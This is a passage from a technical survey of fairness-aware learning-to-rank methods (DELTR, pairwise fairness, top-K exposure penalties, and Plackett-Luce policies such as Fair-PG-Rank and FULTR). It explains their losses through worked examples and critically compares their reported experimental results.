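This formula is known as the softmax. As *An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank* (2019) sets out, ListNet applies it to the relevance labels and to the model's scores, then compares the two sets of probabilities by cross-entropy:

L = −Σ P_label(i) × log P_model(i), over all items i

L is lowest when the two sets match. Comparing the probabilities of complete orderings would capture more, but ten items have 3.6 million orderings and only ten top-one probabilities. *Modeling Label Ambiguity for Neural List-Wise Learning to Rank* (2017) gives this as the reason for using top-one probabilities.

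The loss depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. *Listwise Learning to Rank by Exploring Unique Ratings* (2020) gives the example of two items with labels 2 and 1. Scores of 20 and 1 rank them correctly but give a loss of 5.1, because the gap between the scores is far too large. Scores of 1 and 2 rank them in the wrong order but give a loss of only 1.0.

### DELTR's penalty

Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo (2018), in *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking*, added an exposure penalty to ListNet and called the result DELTR. For each query, its loss is

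L + γ × max(0, E₀ − E₁)²

E₁ is the average exposure of the protected group and E₀ that of everyone else. DELTR approximates an item's exposure by multiplying its top-one probability by the weight of first place, and that weight is 1 with base-2 logarithms. γ determines how much the penalty counts. The goal is equal exposure, so the penalty does not use the relevance labels, and bias in them does not affect it directly.

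Suppose four applicants have test scores of 3 (Man 1), 2 (Man 2), 1 (Woman 1) and 0 (Woman 2), and their relevance labels equal their test scores. The model is a weighted sum of test score and sex. Without a penalty, it reproduces the labels by giving test score a weight of 1 and sex a weight of 0. The men's average top-one probability is then 0.440 and the women's is 0.060. The gap is 0.381, and its square is 0.145.

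With the penalty, the best model keeps the weight of 1 on the test and adds a bonus to both women's scores:

| γ | Women's bonus | Man 1 | Man 2 | Woman 1 | Woman 2 | Gap | Ranking loss L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.381 | 0.948 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.285 | 0.979 |
| 10 | 1.74 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.064 | 1.185 |

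At γ = 1, the bonus reduces the total loss from 1.093 to 1.060. The gap shrinks by a quarter, but the order of the applicants stays the same, because Woman 1 now scores 1.71 and Man 2 still scores 2. She overtakes him only when γ passes about 1.65.

### What top-one probability leaves out

DELTR sorts applicants by score and shows a single list, so exposure changes only when two scores cross. At γ = 10 in the example, the list alternates between men and women, with Man 1 at the top. The gap in top-one probability almost disappears, but under the usual logarithmic weights the women still get 29% less exposure than the men, compared with 43% less before. A larger γ would not help, because the bonus approaches 2 without reaching it, so Woman 1 never passes Man 1.

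Top-one probability also provides little information about lower positions, which receive much of the exposure. Newer methods can train on other measures of exposure. For example, *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) gives a way to estimate gradients for any differentiable loss based on exposure.

The penalty's effect also depends on which features the model can use. If the model in the example cannot use sex, it can reduce the gap only by giving the test less weight. At γ = 10, that weight falls to 0.16 and the gap to 0.08. By DELTR's measure, most of the unfairness has disappeared, but the order of the list does not change. Real data usually has other features that correlate with sex, which give the model more ways to change the order.

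DELTR can therefore include the protected attribute as a feature. This helps when the training labels are biased, because ordinary training may give women a negative weight, which the penalty raises. In *FairSearch*, Zehlike and Castillo add that the model can learn to ignore proxies for the attribute, such as postcodes. But a model with this feature needs each applicant's group at query time, as re-ranking does, and may give a man and a woman with identical qualifications different scores.

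### A one-sided penalty

The penalty is zero whenever the protected group has at least as much exposure as the others. Zehlike and Castillo demonstrate this with 50 artificial items. When all the protected items have lower scores than the rest, raising γ moves them up. When they all have higher scores, DELTR behaves like ordinary ListNet and leaves them on top.

Zehlike and colleagues conclude that DELTR cannot overcompensate, which is true for a single list because the penalty has no effect once exposure is equal. But a model uses the same weights for every query, and extra exposure for women in one list does not cancel a shortfall in another. A strong penalty can therefore raise women's scores until few lists have a shortfall, and by then women may have more exposure than men on average.

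### Choosing the weight of the penalty

In the example, γ = 10 was a strong penalty. In the five experiments by Zehlike and colleagues, γ ranged from 3,000 to 50 million.

The values of γ are large because top-one probabilities get smaller as lists get longer. In a list of 200 people with nearly equal scores, the ranking loss is about 5.3, the natural logarithm of 200. Suppose 20 of them are women with no chance of coming first. The average top-one probability is then 1/180 for men and zero for women, so the squared gap is about 0.00003, and γ has to be about 170,000 for the two terms to be equal. Zehlike and colleagues used γ values of 20,000 and 200,000 in an expert search with training lists of 200 people, most of them non-experts and about 10% women.

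To choose γ, they started from the ratio between the two terms, but they acknowledge that there is no systematic way to choose it. A value that works for one group may be useless for another, even in the same data. In one dataset of law students, the larger of the two values they used was 50,000 when women were the protected group and 50 million when Black students were.

Another approach is to set a limit on unfairness and let the training algorithm find the weight. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making*, argue that a fixed weight usually cannot enforce a fairness requirement. Their algorithm raises the weight while unfairness exceeds the limit and lowers it once unfairness falls below it. Because each training step estimates unfairness from a small random batch of data, the estimate is noisy, so the algorithm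 makes only part of the indicated adjustment each time. In tests that included fair ranking, this kept the weight steadier and met the limits more reliably than standard methods did.

### Fairness averaged over queries

DELTR computes a separate penalty for each query. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness Through Regularization for Learning to Rank*, instead average over the whole training set. They treat each pair of a query and an item as a yes-or-no decision about whether to return the item, and the model's score s, between 0 and 1, is the probability of a yes. Their penalty for statistical parity is

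α × |average s in group 0 − average s in group 1|

where α plays the role of γ. Taking the averages over relevant items only gives *equality of opportunity*, under which a relevant item has the same chance of selection in either group. *Equalised odds* requires this of irrelevant items as well. All three goals concern which items the system returns, regardless of their order. Because the penalty averages over queries, a job site could satisfy parity by returning mostly men for engineering jobs and mostly women for nursing jobs.

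Konstantinov and Lampert also prove a limit on how much less fair a model can be on new queries than on its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the parity gap on new data exceeds the gap on the training data by no more than

8 × √( 2 × (v log(2eNm/v) + log(24/δ)) / (NQ²) )

Here N is the number of training queries, m is the number of items per query, and Q is the smaller group's share of the items. The VC dimension v measures how flexible the model is. The margin shrinks towards zero as N grows, roughly in proportion to √(log N / N).

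In practice, the guarantee is weak. With v = 10, δ = 0.05 and a million queries with about nine items each and 32% of items in the smaller group, the margin is still 0.45, while the gap cannot exceed 1. With 652 queries, the number in one of the paper's two datasets, the margin is about 9, so the bound guarantees nothing.

The experimental results are better evidence. Konstantinov and Lampert used two datasets. The first has 652 queries from the search engine Semantic Scholar, with groups based on a rough measure of authors' seniority. The second, MS MARCO, has about a million questions with passages from the web, which they grouped by internet domain. The penalty weights that did not significantly reduce ranking quality reduced unfairness by an average of 27% on the first dataset and 24% on the second.

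DELTR, which was designed for a different goal, achieved 14% on the first dataset, and its software could not handle the second. A version of the new penalty that worked query by query, as DELTR does, slightly increased unfairness on the first dataset. Part of the advantage of averaging comes from the test itself, since the measures of unfairness also average over queries.

### Comparing pairs

Pairwise fairness concerns whether a model's chance of putting two items in the right order depends on the items' groups. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, developed it for a large recommendation system at Google. Their basic measure is the probability that an item the user clicks ranks above a relevant item the user does not click. They compare items that hold users' interest equally well after the click, so clickbait does not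 distort the results.

They use an example with three items from group A and three from group B to show why pairs within a group and pairs across groups need separate measures:

| Ranking | Clicked item | Correct pairs | Correct within group | Correct across groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3 | A1 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 | B1 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 |

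Both rankings have the same overall accuracy, but the second places every item from group A above an item from group B that the user wanted.

To collect unbiased data, Beutel and colleagues showed some users two randomly chosen relevant items in positions two and three, in random order. For each pair, they subtract the unclicked item's score from the clicked item's score. Their penalty is the absolute correlation, across pairs, between this difference and the clicked item's group. It is high if the difference tends to be larger when the clicked item belongs to one group than when it belongs to the other. They do not prove that the penalty achieves pairwise fairness.

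The protected group in Google's test made up about 0.2% of items. In pairs across groups, accuracy was 35.6% higher for other items than for the protected group. The penalty reduced this gap to 2.6%, partly by lowering accuracy for the other items. Users' overall engagement did not change in most live experiments, but the group was so small that even a large loss of quality within it would barely affect overall engagement. Google knew the group of only a small share of its items, which was enough for training but not for re-ranking.

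A ranking can have perfect pairwise accuracy and still be far from parity. When the six software engineers are in order of relevance, every pair is correct, but a man ranks above a woman in all nine mixed pairs. In *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2019) also define *pairwise statistical parity*, which requires each group to rank higher in half of the mixed pairs, whatever the labels. They suggest it for groups that are too different to compare, or when the people who supply the labels cannot compare them reliably. Neither pairwise accuracy nor pairwise statistical parity takes account of position, so a mistake at the top of the list counts the same as one at the bottom.

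Narasimhan and colleagues also replace the fixed penalty with a constraint. The model maximises the share of all pairs it orders correctly, while its accuracy on the two kinds of mixed pair may differ by at most a set tolerance. Training works like a game in which one player adjusts the model and the other raises the weight of any constraint the model breaks. This produces a random mixture of several models.

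The table shows the share of test pairs ranked in the right order, with the accuracy gap between groups in brackets. The tolerance in training was 0.01.

| Data and groups | No constraint | Beutel's penalty | Constraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated, two groups | 0.92 (0.28) | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.86 (0.01) |
| Business search, chains and others | 0.70 (0.06) | 0.69 (0.05) | 0.68 (0.00) |
| Expert search, women and men | 0.53 (0.96) | 0.55 (0.09) | 0.54 (0.10) |
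| Crime by community, share of Black residents | 0.93 (0.18) | 0.91 (0.10) | 0.81 (0.04) |

In the expert search, the unconstrained model treated being a woman as a strong sign of expertise, and correcting this made the ranking slightly more accurate. But the gap on test data was ten times the tolerance, probably because there were only 48 search topics. On the crime data, the constraint left less than half the gap that the penalty did, but made the ranking much less accurate.

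### Training for fairness in the top K

Two groups can have equal average exposure over a whole list but very unequal exposure at the top. Suppose a list of 50 men and 50 women starts with ten men, followed by all the women and then the other 40 men. Under logarithmic weights, the women's average exposure is only 7% below the men's, but an employer who interviews only the top ten candidates will not interview any women.

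*Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* therefore counts exposure only in the first K places. For each group, it adds up the softmax exposure of members in the top K and divides by the size of the whole group. The penalty is half the squared difference between the two results, multiplied by a weight C. Unlike DELTR's penalty, it applies whichever group has the higher result.

Membership of the top K is difficult to train on, because it switches abruptly between yes and no and finding it normally requires sorting every list. The method gets around this in three steps:

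1. **Find a threshold.** An item is in the top K if its score h is above the (K + 1)th highest score. That score is the value of λ that minimises (K + ε)λ + Σ max(0, h − λ), where ε is between 0 and 1. Raising λ slightly adds K + ε to the first term for each unit, and subtracts the number of scores above λ from the second. The two effects change balance exactly at the (K + 1)th score.
2. **Smooth the switch.** A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, replaces the yes-or-no test of whether an item's score is above λ. The threshold problem gets a similar smoothing, so that a small change in the model changes λ smoothly too.
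3. **Update the estimates.** The algorithm keeps running averages of the quantities it needs and adjusts λ a little at each step, using small random samples of items.

The ranking loss can be ListNet's or a smooth approximation of NDCG. The paper proves that, if the scores are bounded and change smoothly with the model's weights, on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps are enough to bring the expected squared gradient of the total loss below ε². (This ε is a target accuracy, unrelated to the one in the threshold formula.) Training reaches a point where small changes to the model hardly alter the loss. The theorem does not establish that this is the best model, or how small the exposure gap will be. In practice, the algorithm ignores how changes in the scores affect the sigmoid in step 2. This simplifies the calculation but departs from the version in the proof.

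The experiments used film ratings, so the groups were types of film, not people. The researchers compared horror films with others, and documentaries with others, using MovieLens, which has 20 million ratings by 138,000 users. They also compared films released before 1990 with later ones, using 20 million Netflix ratings. For each test user, a neural network ranked five films the user had rated and 300 the user had not.

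The table gives NDCG and, after the slash, the exposure gap in the top K. All the fair methods use a penalty weight of 100,000.

| Method | K = 50 | K = 100 | K = 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NDCG loss, no penalty | 0.577 / 0.0139 | 0.591 / 0.0069 | 0.597 / 0.0034 |
| New method, top-K penalty | 0.572 / 0.0095 | 0.585 / 0.0042 | 0.590 / 0.0012 |
| New method, whole-list penalty | 0.574 / 0.0103 | 0.589 / 0.0063 | 0.595 / 0.0012 |
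| NDCG loss with DELTR's penalty | 0.571 / 0.0135 | 0.586 / 0.0048 | 0.591 / 0.0011 |
| DELTR | 0.545 / 0.0114 | 0.566 / 0.0042 | 0.559 / 0.0008 |

At K = 50, the top-K penalty reduces the gap by 32% and NDCG by about 1%. Applying the penalty to the whole list reduces the gap by 26%, so focusing on the top adds only a little. The difference is larger at K = 100, where the top-K version reduces the gap by 39% and the whole-list version by 9%. At K = 200, which is two thirds of the list, the whole-list version has the same gap as the top-K version and a higher NDCG. The differences in NDCG between the two versions are far smaller than the reported standard deviations of around 0.05.

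The paper still concludes that its methods consistently beat the alternatives, based on trade-off curves that vary the penalty weight C from zero to about a billion. The table covers only one weight, and the same weight can give a different balance between ranking quality and fairness in each method. DELTR's lower NDCG comes mainly from its ListNet loss, since DELTR scores only 0.550 at K = 50 even without a penalty.

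Training with the top-K penalty took 127 minutes, compared with 84 for DELTR. An earlier method based on adversarial training took more than 25 hours. The top-K method handles only two groups, and engineers have to tune about ten settings besides C.

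## Training randomised ranking policies under exposure constraints

DELTR trains on top-one probabilities but shows a sorted list, so its penalty can shrink without any applicant changing position. Other in-processing methods train a randomised ranking, also called a ranking policy, and draw every list from it, so the exposure they control in training is the exposure that items get in use.

### From sorting to sampling

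Training usually follows a gradient, which measures how much the result changes when each weight in the model changes slightly. Sorting provides no useful gradient. If Woman 1's score rises from 0.79 to 0.795, she stays in fourth place, and DCG and exposure don't change. Both jump when her score passes Man 3's 0.80.

If the system instead draws the order at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores, then expected DCG and expected exposure change smoothly. The usual choice is the Plackett-Luce model. It fills the list from the top, and each remaining item's chance of taking the next place is proportional to the exponential of its score:

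P(ranking) = Π exp(s(k)) / Σ exp(s(j)), over all positions k, where j runs over the items at position k and below

Suppose items A, B and C have scores of 1.10, 0.69 and 0, whose exponentials are 3, 2 and 1. A comes first with probability 3/6. If it does, B comes second with probability 2/3.

| Order | Calculation | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 3/6 × 2/3 | 0.333 |
| A, C, B | 3/6 × 1/3 | 0.167 |
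| B, A, C | 2/6 × 3/4 | 0.250 |
| B, C, A | 2/6 × 1/4 | 0.083 |
| C, A, B | 1/6 × 3/5 | 0.100 |
| C, B, A | 1/6 × 2/5 | 0.067 |

With logarithmic position weights, the expected exposures are 0.80 for A, 0.72 for B and 0.62 for C. The size of the scores controls how random the lists are. Multiplying all three by ten would put A first 98% of the time.

A computer can draw a whole list with exactly the probabilities above by adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each score and sorting the results once.

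Random order also limits how much small errors in the scores change exposure, whereas in a sorted list an arbitrarily small error can swap two items. *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (2026) proves that, when exposures are scaled to add up to 1, their total change is at most √(m − 1) times the largest error in any score, where m is the number of items. For ten items and a largest error of 0.1, this bound is 0.3.

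A policy almost exactly reproduces the linear program's equal-exposure matrix for the six software engineers if it gives scores of 20 to Man 1 and Woman 1, 10 to Man 2 and Woman 2, and 0 to the other two. Policies with one score per item can't always come this close, and *Scoring Is Not Enough* (2026) examines the trade-offs they miss.

### Learning from sampled lists

Twenty items have too many orders for a computer to calculate expected utility exactly, so training relies on samples. A standard identity from reinforcement learning makes this possible:

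gradient of expected utility = average over sampled lists of (utility of the list × gradient of its log probability)

Each update makes lists with high utility more likely. This policy gradient method is called REINFORCE.

If only A is relevant, a list's DCG is the weight of A's position, and the policy's average DCG is 0.796. Training usually subtracts this average, called a baseline, from each list's DCG before updating the policy.

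If the system draws A, B, C, the DCG is 1, which is 0.204 above average. The log probability of this list rises by 0.5 per unit increase in A's score and falls by 0.5 per unit increase in C's. The update therefore raises A's score by 0.102 times a small step size and lowers C's by the same amount.

If the policy draws C, B, A, the DCG is 0.5, which is 0.296 below average. Raising A's score makes this list less likely, at a rate of 1.1, so the update raises A's score by 0.325. Without the baseline, the same list would have lowered A's score by 0.55 because its DCG is positive. Both versions give the right gradient on average, but the baseline makes the estimates much less noisy.

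### Fair-PG-Rank

Singh and Joachims (2019), in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, used this approach to train for utility and fairness together. Their algorithm, Fair-PG-Rank, maximises

average utility − λ × average disparity

over the training queries. The utility can be any ranking measure, and they use NDCG. For single items, the disparity of a query is

D = (1/|H|) × Σ max(0, v(i)/M(i) − v(j)/M(j)), over all pairs (i, j) in H

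v is an item's expected exposure and M is its merit, which the paper sets equal to relevance. H contains every pair (i, j) in which both items have positive merit and i has at least as much merit as j. The group version compares the average exposure and average merit of two groups in the same way.

The measure counts a gap only when the item with more merit gets more exposure per unit of merit. It doesn't count excess exposure for items with less merit. That excess can be unavoidable because even the last positions in a ranking get some attention.

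For the six engineers in order of relevance, the group disparity is 0.375, the same as in FairCo. If the women's relevance drops to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the disparity of the sorted list is zero. It is also zero if the women keep their original relevance but all three rank above the slightly more relevant men, an order that only the utility term discourages.

A completely random order always has zero disparity, because it gives all items equal exposure, which means better items get less exposure per unit of merit. Low disparity is therefore a good result only if the ranking is still useful.

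Each round of training has four steps:

1. Pick a training query and score its items.
2. Draw a sample of lists from the Plackett-Luce model, 10 or 25 in the experiments.
3. Calculate the utility and exposures of each list.
4. Adjust the model's weights along the gradient of utility minus λ times the gradient of disparity.

The objective also includes a small reward for randomness, so that the policy doesn't converge on a single order too early. λ sets the balance between utility and fairness, as γ does in DELTR. To keep disparity below a specific limit, a site has to try several values of λ.

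Singh and Joachims first checked that the method ranks well without a fairness term. On a Yahoo search dataset with 19,944 training queries, it scored an NDCG of 0.761 for the top ten results with a linear model and 0.771 with a small neural network. RankSVM, an established linear method, scored 0.759, and boosted decision trees scored 0.790.

They then trained for individual fairness on the same data. As λ increased, disparity fell to zero, but NDCG fell too. The results on new queries closely matched those on the training queries.

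### When a feature is biased

The strongest argument for fair training comes from their artificial dataset. It has 100 queries with ten candidates each, on average eight from a majority group and two from a minority. Each candidate has two features, x₁ and x₂, drawn uniformly between 0 and 3. Relevance is the sum of the two, capped at 5. For minority candidates, however, the model always receives zero for x₂.

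Suppose a minority candidate has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 2, for a true relevance of 4, and a majority candidate has 1.5 for both, for a true relevance of 3. If the minority candidate's x₂ is recorded as 0, a model that adds the two features scores them 2 and 3, which is the wrong order. A model that uses only x₁ scores them 2 and 1.5, which is the right order, but it discards useful information about the majority.

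As λ increased, Fair-PG-Rank gave x₂ less weight relative to x₁. It could do this because the training labels showed the minority's true relevance. If the labels had the same bias as x₂, the data would not reveal the bias.

Re-ranking uses estimated relevance, so errors in the estimates carry over into the rankings. An ordinary linear regression on this data estimates average relevance at about 3.2 for the majority and 2.3 for the minority, although the true average is 3 for both. Allocating exposure in proportion to these estimates would give minority candidates about 30% less than majority candidates. When Singh and Joachims used such estimates in a version of their 2018 linear program, tightening the fairness constraint made the rankings less fair. DELTR's penalty had little effect on disparity.

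The comparison is weak evidence against re-ranking. A regression that also took each candidate's group as an input could learn that the minority's scores are about 1.5 too low, giving the linear program much better estimates. The constraint printed in the paper's appendix also limits the gap in the opposite direction from the one the disparity measure counts. If the experiment used it as printed, that could itself explain why the rankings became less fair.

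The last test used the German credit data, with gender as the group. Each query had ten people, about one in five of whom were creditworthy. Fair-PG-Rank again reduced disparity with some loss of NDCG, and its results were similar over five runs. The linear program and DELTR did not achieve a useful trade-off.

### Learning from clicks

Fair-PG-Rank needs a relevance label for every training item, but most sites have only clicks. Yadav, Du and Joachims (2021) adapted it to clicks as FULTR in *Policy-Gradient Training of Fair and Unbiased Ranking Functions*. Like FairCo, FULTR divides each click by the probability that the user examined the item, but it can learn from old click logs, while FairCo learns as it serves new rankings.

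The correction is straightforward for utility, but for fairness, dividing exposure by estimated merit reintroduces a bias. Suppose a group has two relevant items, and users always examine one and examine the other half the time. The corrected clicks add up to 1 or 3 with equal probability, so the estimated merit averages 2, the true value. But the average of 1/1 and 1/3 is 0.67, while the true value of 1/merit is 0.5.

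FULTR therefore multiplies instead of dividing. For groups 1 and 2, its disparity is

D = merit of group 2 × exposure of group 1 − merit of group 1 × exposure of group 2

D is zero when exposure is proportional to merit, and corrected clicks give an unbiased estimate of it. FULTR averages D over all queries before squaring it and multiplying by λ, so surplus exposure for one group in some queries can cancel a shortfall in others.

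Yadav and colleagues tested FULTR on simulated clicks. They grouped the web pages in MSLR by a quality score, and the German credit applicants by whether the loan was for a radio or television. FULTR brought disparity close to zero on both datasets but lost some DCG. With 120,000 clicks on MSLR, its results were almost identical to those from training on the true labels.

When Fair-PG-Rank treated clicks as relevance labels, DCG fell and disparity rose as λ increased. Correcting the clicks but keeping the division did not fix this. Part of FULTR's advantage comes from the test, which measures disparity averaged over queries, as FULTR's objective does. Leaving group membership out of the model did not produce fair exposure either.

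A re-ranking method based on equity of attention came close to zero disparity on the credit data but failed on MSLR. It succeeded on MSLR when given the true relevance labels, so the failure came from the relevance estimates. The regression underestimated one group's relevance by 14.05% on MSLR and the other's by 0.09%. On the credit data, the errors were 15.86% and 19.47%, which largely cancel when the method compares the groups.

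Mistaken clicks are a bigger problem for fairness than for utility. If users click on 10% of the irrelevant items they examine, more data still leads to the best policy for utility, but the disparity estimate remains wrong. Yadav and colleagues found that about three times as much data did not help. They corrected the estimate by placing items known to be irrelevant in some lists, measuring how often users clicked on them, and subtracting that rate.

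More groups also require more data. With seven groups and 4,000 clicks, a substantial disparity remained even at the highest λ, but 12,000 clicks brought it close to zero. As in FairCo's tests, the simulated clicks followed the attention model that the correction assumes.

### Getting more from each sample

The basic policy gradient raises or lowers the probability of every placement in a list together, so if the first item is excellent and the rest are poor, all of those placements become more likely. Oosterhuis's *Computationally Efficient Optimization of Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Fairness* (2021) introduces PL-Rank, which credits each placement only with the value at or after it. PL-Rank also uses the placement probabilities, so a relevant item's score can rise even if the item never appears near the top of a sampled list.

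The basic method needed about 1,000 sampled lists per query to approach its best results. Crediting each placement separately reduced this to about 100. The table shows DCG in the top five after equal training time.

| Method | Yahoo, 100 minutes | MSLR, 120 minutes | Istella, 200 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic policy gradient | 11.03 | 8.21 | 18.75 |
| Separate credit for each placement | 11.31 | 8.33 | 19.23 |
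| PL-Rank | 11.42 | 8.39 | 19.38 |

The basic policy-gradient method in this comparison had no baseline, unlike Fair-PG-Rank, so the table probably overstates the weakness of earlier fair methods. To train for fairness, PL-Rank replaces each item's relevance with the effect that slightly more exposure for that item would have on the fairness measure. In the fairness test, PL-Rank was only slightly better than the method that credits each placement separately.

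Oosterhuis (2022), in *Learning-to-Rank at the Speed of Sampling*, reduced the computing time to about that of sorting. But some intermediate values can become extremely large or small, and the resulting rounding errors eventually spoil the gradient. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* avoids this with a baseline and an exact calculation for first place, which reduces random variation in the estimate. Its method trained faster than PL-Rank, produced better rankings, and remained stable over long training runs. On graphics processors, it took no more computing time.

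### A limit that holds for every query

A penalty averaged over training queries does not guarantee fairness for any particular query. *End-to-end Learning for Fair Ranking Systems* therefore makes the linear program the last layer of the model. A neural network predicts relevance, and the program turns the predictions into the best randomised ranking that keeps each group's average exposure within a distance δ of the overall average. The program also runs when the system is in use, so this limit holds for new queries.

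Training the network through the optimisation program is difficult because the program's best solution stays the same under small changes in the predictions and then jumps, as a sorted order does. The method therefore solves the program twice for each training query, once with the true relevance and once with the prediction error doubled. If the second solution gives an item more exposure than the first, the item's predicted relevance was too high, and training lowers it.

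The program enforces the fairness limit, so the network doesn't have to learn anything about fairness. In tests on the data that Yadav and colleagues used, with lists of 20, the method had higher DCG than FULTR and DELTR at similar levels of fairness. Neither FULTR nor DELTR met a given limit on every query. Raising λ did not reliably make them fairer, whereas δ sets the limit directly.

With 100,000 training examples, each pass through the data took 398 seconds, compared with 60 for FULTR. But one pass was enough, while FULTR needed 18, so the total was 398 seconds against 1,080. With 5,000 examples, FULTR was faster overall. Long lists make the program slow to solve, both in training and in use.

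If the limit depends on merit, the guarantee is only as accurate as the relevance figures in the constraint. DCG was close to the maximum possible even under strict limits, which suggests these test datasets are fairly easy. *Learning Fair Ranking Policies via Differentiable Optimization of Ordered Weighted Averages* (2024) extends this kind of training to objectives that can give extra weight to the worst-off group.

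### A limit that holds for every list

All the policies described so far are fair only on average over the lists they draw. *Optimizing Group-Fair Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Ex-Post Fairness* (Gorantla, Bhansali and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example. A recruitment site tosses a coin to choose between two groups, then shows ten candidates from the chosen group. Each group gets five places per list on average, but no recruiter sees a mixed list.

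Re-ranking each list can correct the number of items from each group, but the model was trained to produce lists that users never see. Redrawing each list until it is fair is often too slow. For example, if ten large, equally strong groups must each have exactly one of the top ten places, only about one list in 2,800 qualifies.

Group-Fair-PL builds limits on the number of items from each group into the ranking policy. It first allocates places to the groups at random within the limits, as in Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis's earlier re-ranking method. A separate Plackett-Luce model for each group then fills that group's places. The allocation of places does not depend on the scores, so training only has to improve the order within each group, which PL-Rank can do.

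As in the earlier method, the policy never compares scores between groups. If evaluators halve every woman's relevance score, the best order among the women stays the same. Gorantla and colleagues simulated this kind of bias in film ratings, the German credit data and US mortgage applications by multiplying some groups' training labels by a factor below one. Judged by the original labels, Group-Fair-PL had a higher NDCG than an ordinary Plackett-Luce model trained on the altered labels, and nearly matched one trained on the originals. It also almost always beat ordinary training followed by re-ranking.

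Ignoring differences in relevance between groups lowers ranking quality when the differences are real. Suppose the top two places must go to one male and one female engineer, and the three women's relevance scores are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. A policy that ignores the difference between groups still puts a woman first half the time, so the average DCG of the two places is 17% lower than if the man always came first. Gorantla and colleagues found no loss of NDCG on their unaltered data, but that result may not carry over to groups whose relevance differs this much.

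Training was also slow, taking 12 to 51 times as long as unconstrained PL-Rank. Most of that time was spent sampling the allocations of ranking positions.

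## Re-ranking and fair training compared

Zehlike and colleagues compared DELTR, a fair training method, with re-ranking by FA\*IR on the same data and found that fair training usually lost less relevance for the same gain in exposure. A 2026 theorem supports re-ranking, because a model that scores each item separately can't reach some of the best combinations of utility and fairness. The two results rest on different assumptions about how good the relevance scores are and whether fairness has to hold in every list.

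### Five experiments with DELTR

The experiments used three datasets. The first comes from the mailing lists of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). For each of 60 topics, the ranker had to find the 7 to 20 experts among 1,092 people who had written to the lists. The second covers five years of students at an engineering school, about 675 a year, and the third is a 10% sample of 21,792 US law students. For both student datasets, the ranker had to predict the order of first-year grades from school grades and admission tests.

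Zehlike and colleagues compared five kinds of ranker, all trained with ListNet:

- The standard ranker uses the protected attribute as an ordinary feature.
- The group-blind ranker leaves it out.
- DELTR uses it and adds the exposure penalty, with a small or a large weight γ.
- The pre-processing method reorders the training lists with FA\*IR, then trains the standard ranker on them.
- The post-processing method trains the standard ranker and re-ranks its output with FA\*IR.

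FA\*IR's target p was the protected group's share of the data (p\* in the table), or 0.1 above or below it. Relevance was measured on W3C by the share of true experts in the top ten, and on the student data by Kendall's tau, which rises with the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order. The paper plots its results without printing the values, so the table shows which method did better but not by how much.

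| Data and protected group | p\* | γ, small / large | Highest relevance | DELTR and re-ranking with FA\*IR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W3C, women | 0.105 | 20,000 / 200,000 | Group-blind | DELTR more relevant, re-ranking at the highest p closer to equal exposure |
| Engineering, women | 0.202 | 3,000 / 50,000 | Standard, level with DELTR at small γ | Both near equal exposure at their strongest settings, DELTR more relevant |
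| Engineering, public-school students | 0.348 | 100,000 / 5 million | Standard and DELTR | Same exposure at the highest p, DELTR more relevant |
| Law, women | 0.437 | 3,000 / 50,000 | Standard, by a little | DELTR much more relevant at the same exposure |
| Law, Black students | 0.064 | 1 million / 50 million | Group-blind | Re-ranking at p\* gave slightly more exposure than DELTR at small γ, DELTR more relevant |

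According to the paper's abstract, DELTR beat the other two fair methods on both relevance and exposure in every scenario. In the detailed results, however, re-ranking sometimes gave the protected group more exposure than DELTR did.

Pre-processing was the least reliable method. If p was too low, FA\*IR left the training lists unchanged. If p was too high, the model learned to rank women at the top because they were women, which sharply lowered relevance.

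### Where fairness raised relevance

Zehlike and colleagues added the bias to the W3C data because they knew of no document-search dataset with proven discrimination. They ordered each training list of 200 people with male experts first, then female experts, male non-experts and female non-experts. A typical list had one to three women among the experts and about 20 women at the bottom, so being a woman predicted a low rank. The standard ranker put all the women last, including the experts.

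The group-blind ranker couldn't learn this pattern. It spread women evenly through the list and found the most experts. DELTR with the large γ came closest to the group-blind ranker's results.

Making the ranking fairer raised its relevance here because the added bias was unrelated to expertise and did not affect the test. The top-ten measure counts experts of either sex equally. If the assessors had overlooked some female experts, the test labels would have been biased too, and a fairer ranking could have scored lower.

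Zehlike and colleagues see no conflict between fairness and relevance in one other case, the comparison by type of school. Students from public schools did worse on the admission test but earned higher university grades than private-school students with the same test score. A model given the type of school can correct for this, and the standard ranker did. It already gave public-school students more exposure than private-school students, so DELTR's penalty was zero and changed nothing. The group-blind ranker was much worse on both relevance and exposure, so the gain came from using the protected attribute as a feature.

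Leaving out the protected attribute was the best choice for W3C but one of the worst for the comparison by school. Zehlike and colleagues present DELTR as a method for designers who can't tell in advance whether leaving it out will work well.

### Where fairness cost relevance

In the engineering data, women had lower test scores and lower first-year grades than men. The standard ranker exaggerated the difference and placed women lower than their grades justified. The group-blind ranker gave women far more exposure and lost only a little relevance. Moving further towards equal exposure reduced relevance more with either fair method, because the measured grades differed between the groups.

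Among the law students, men and women differed much less, but the standard ranker still greatly reduced women's exposure. A small γ restored much of the lost exposure with almost no loss of relevance. With the large γ, DELTR's rankings were about as relevant as those of the group-blind ranker.

The standard ranker put all Black law students at the bottom, including those with good grades and test scores. The group-blind ranker placed them only slightly below white students and had the highest relevance of any method. DELTR could raise their exposure further, but relevance then fell.

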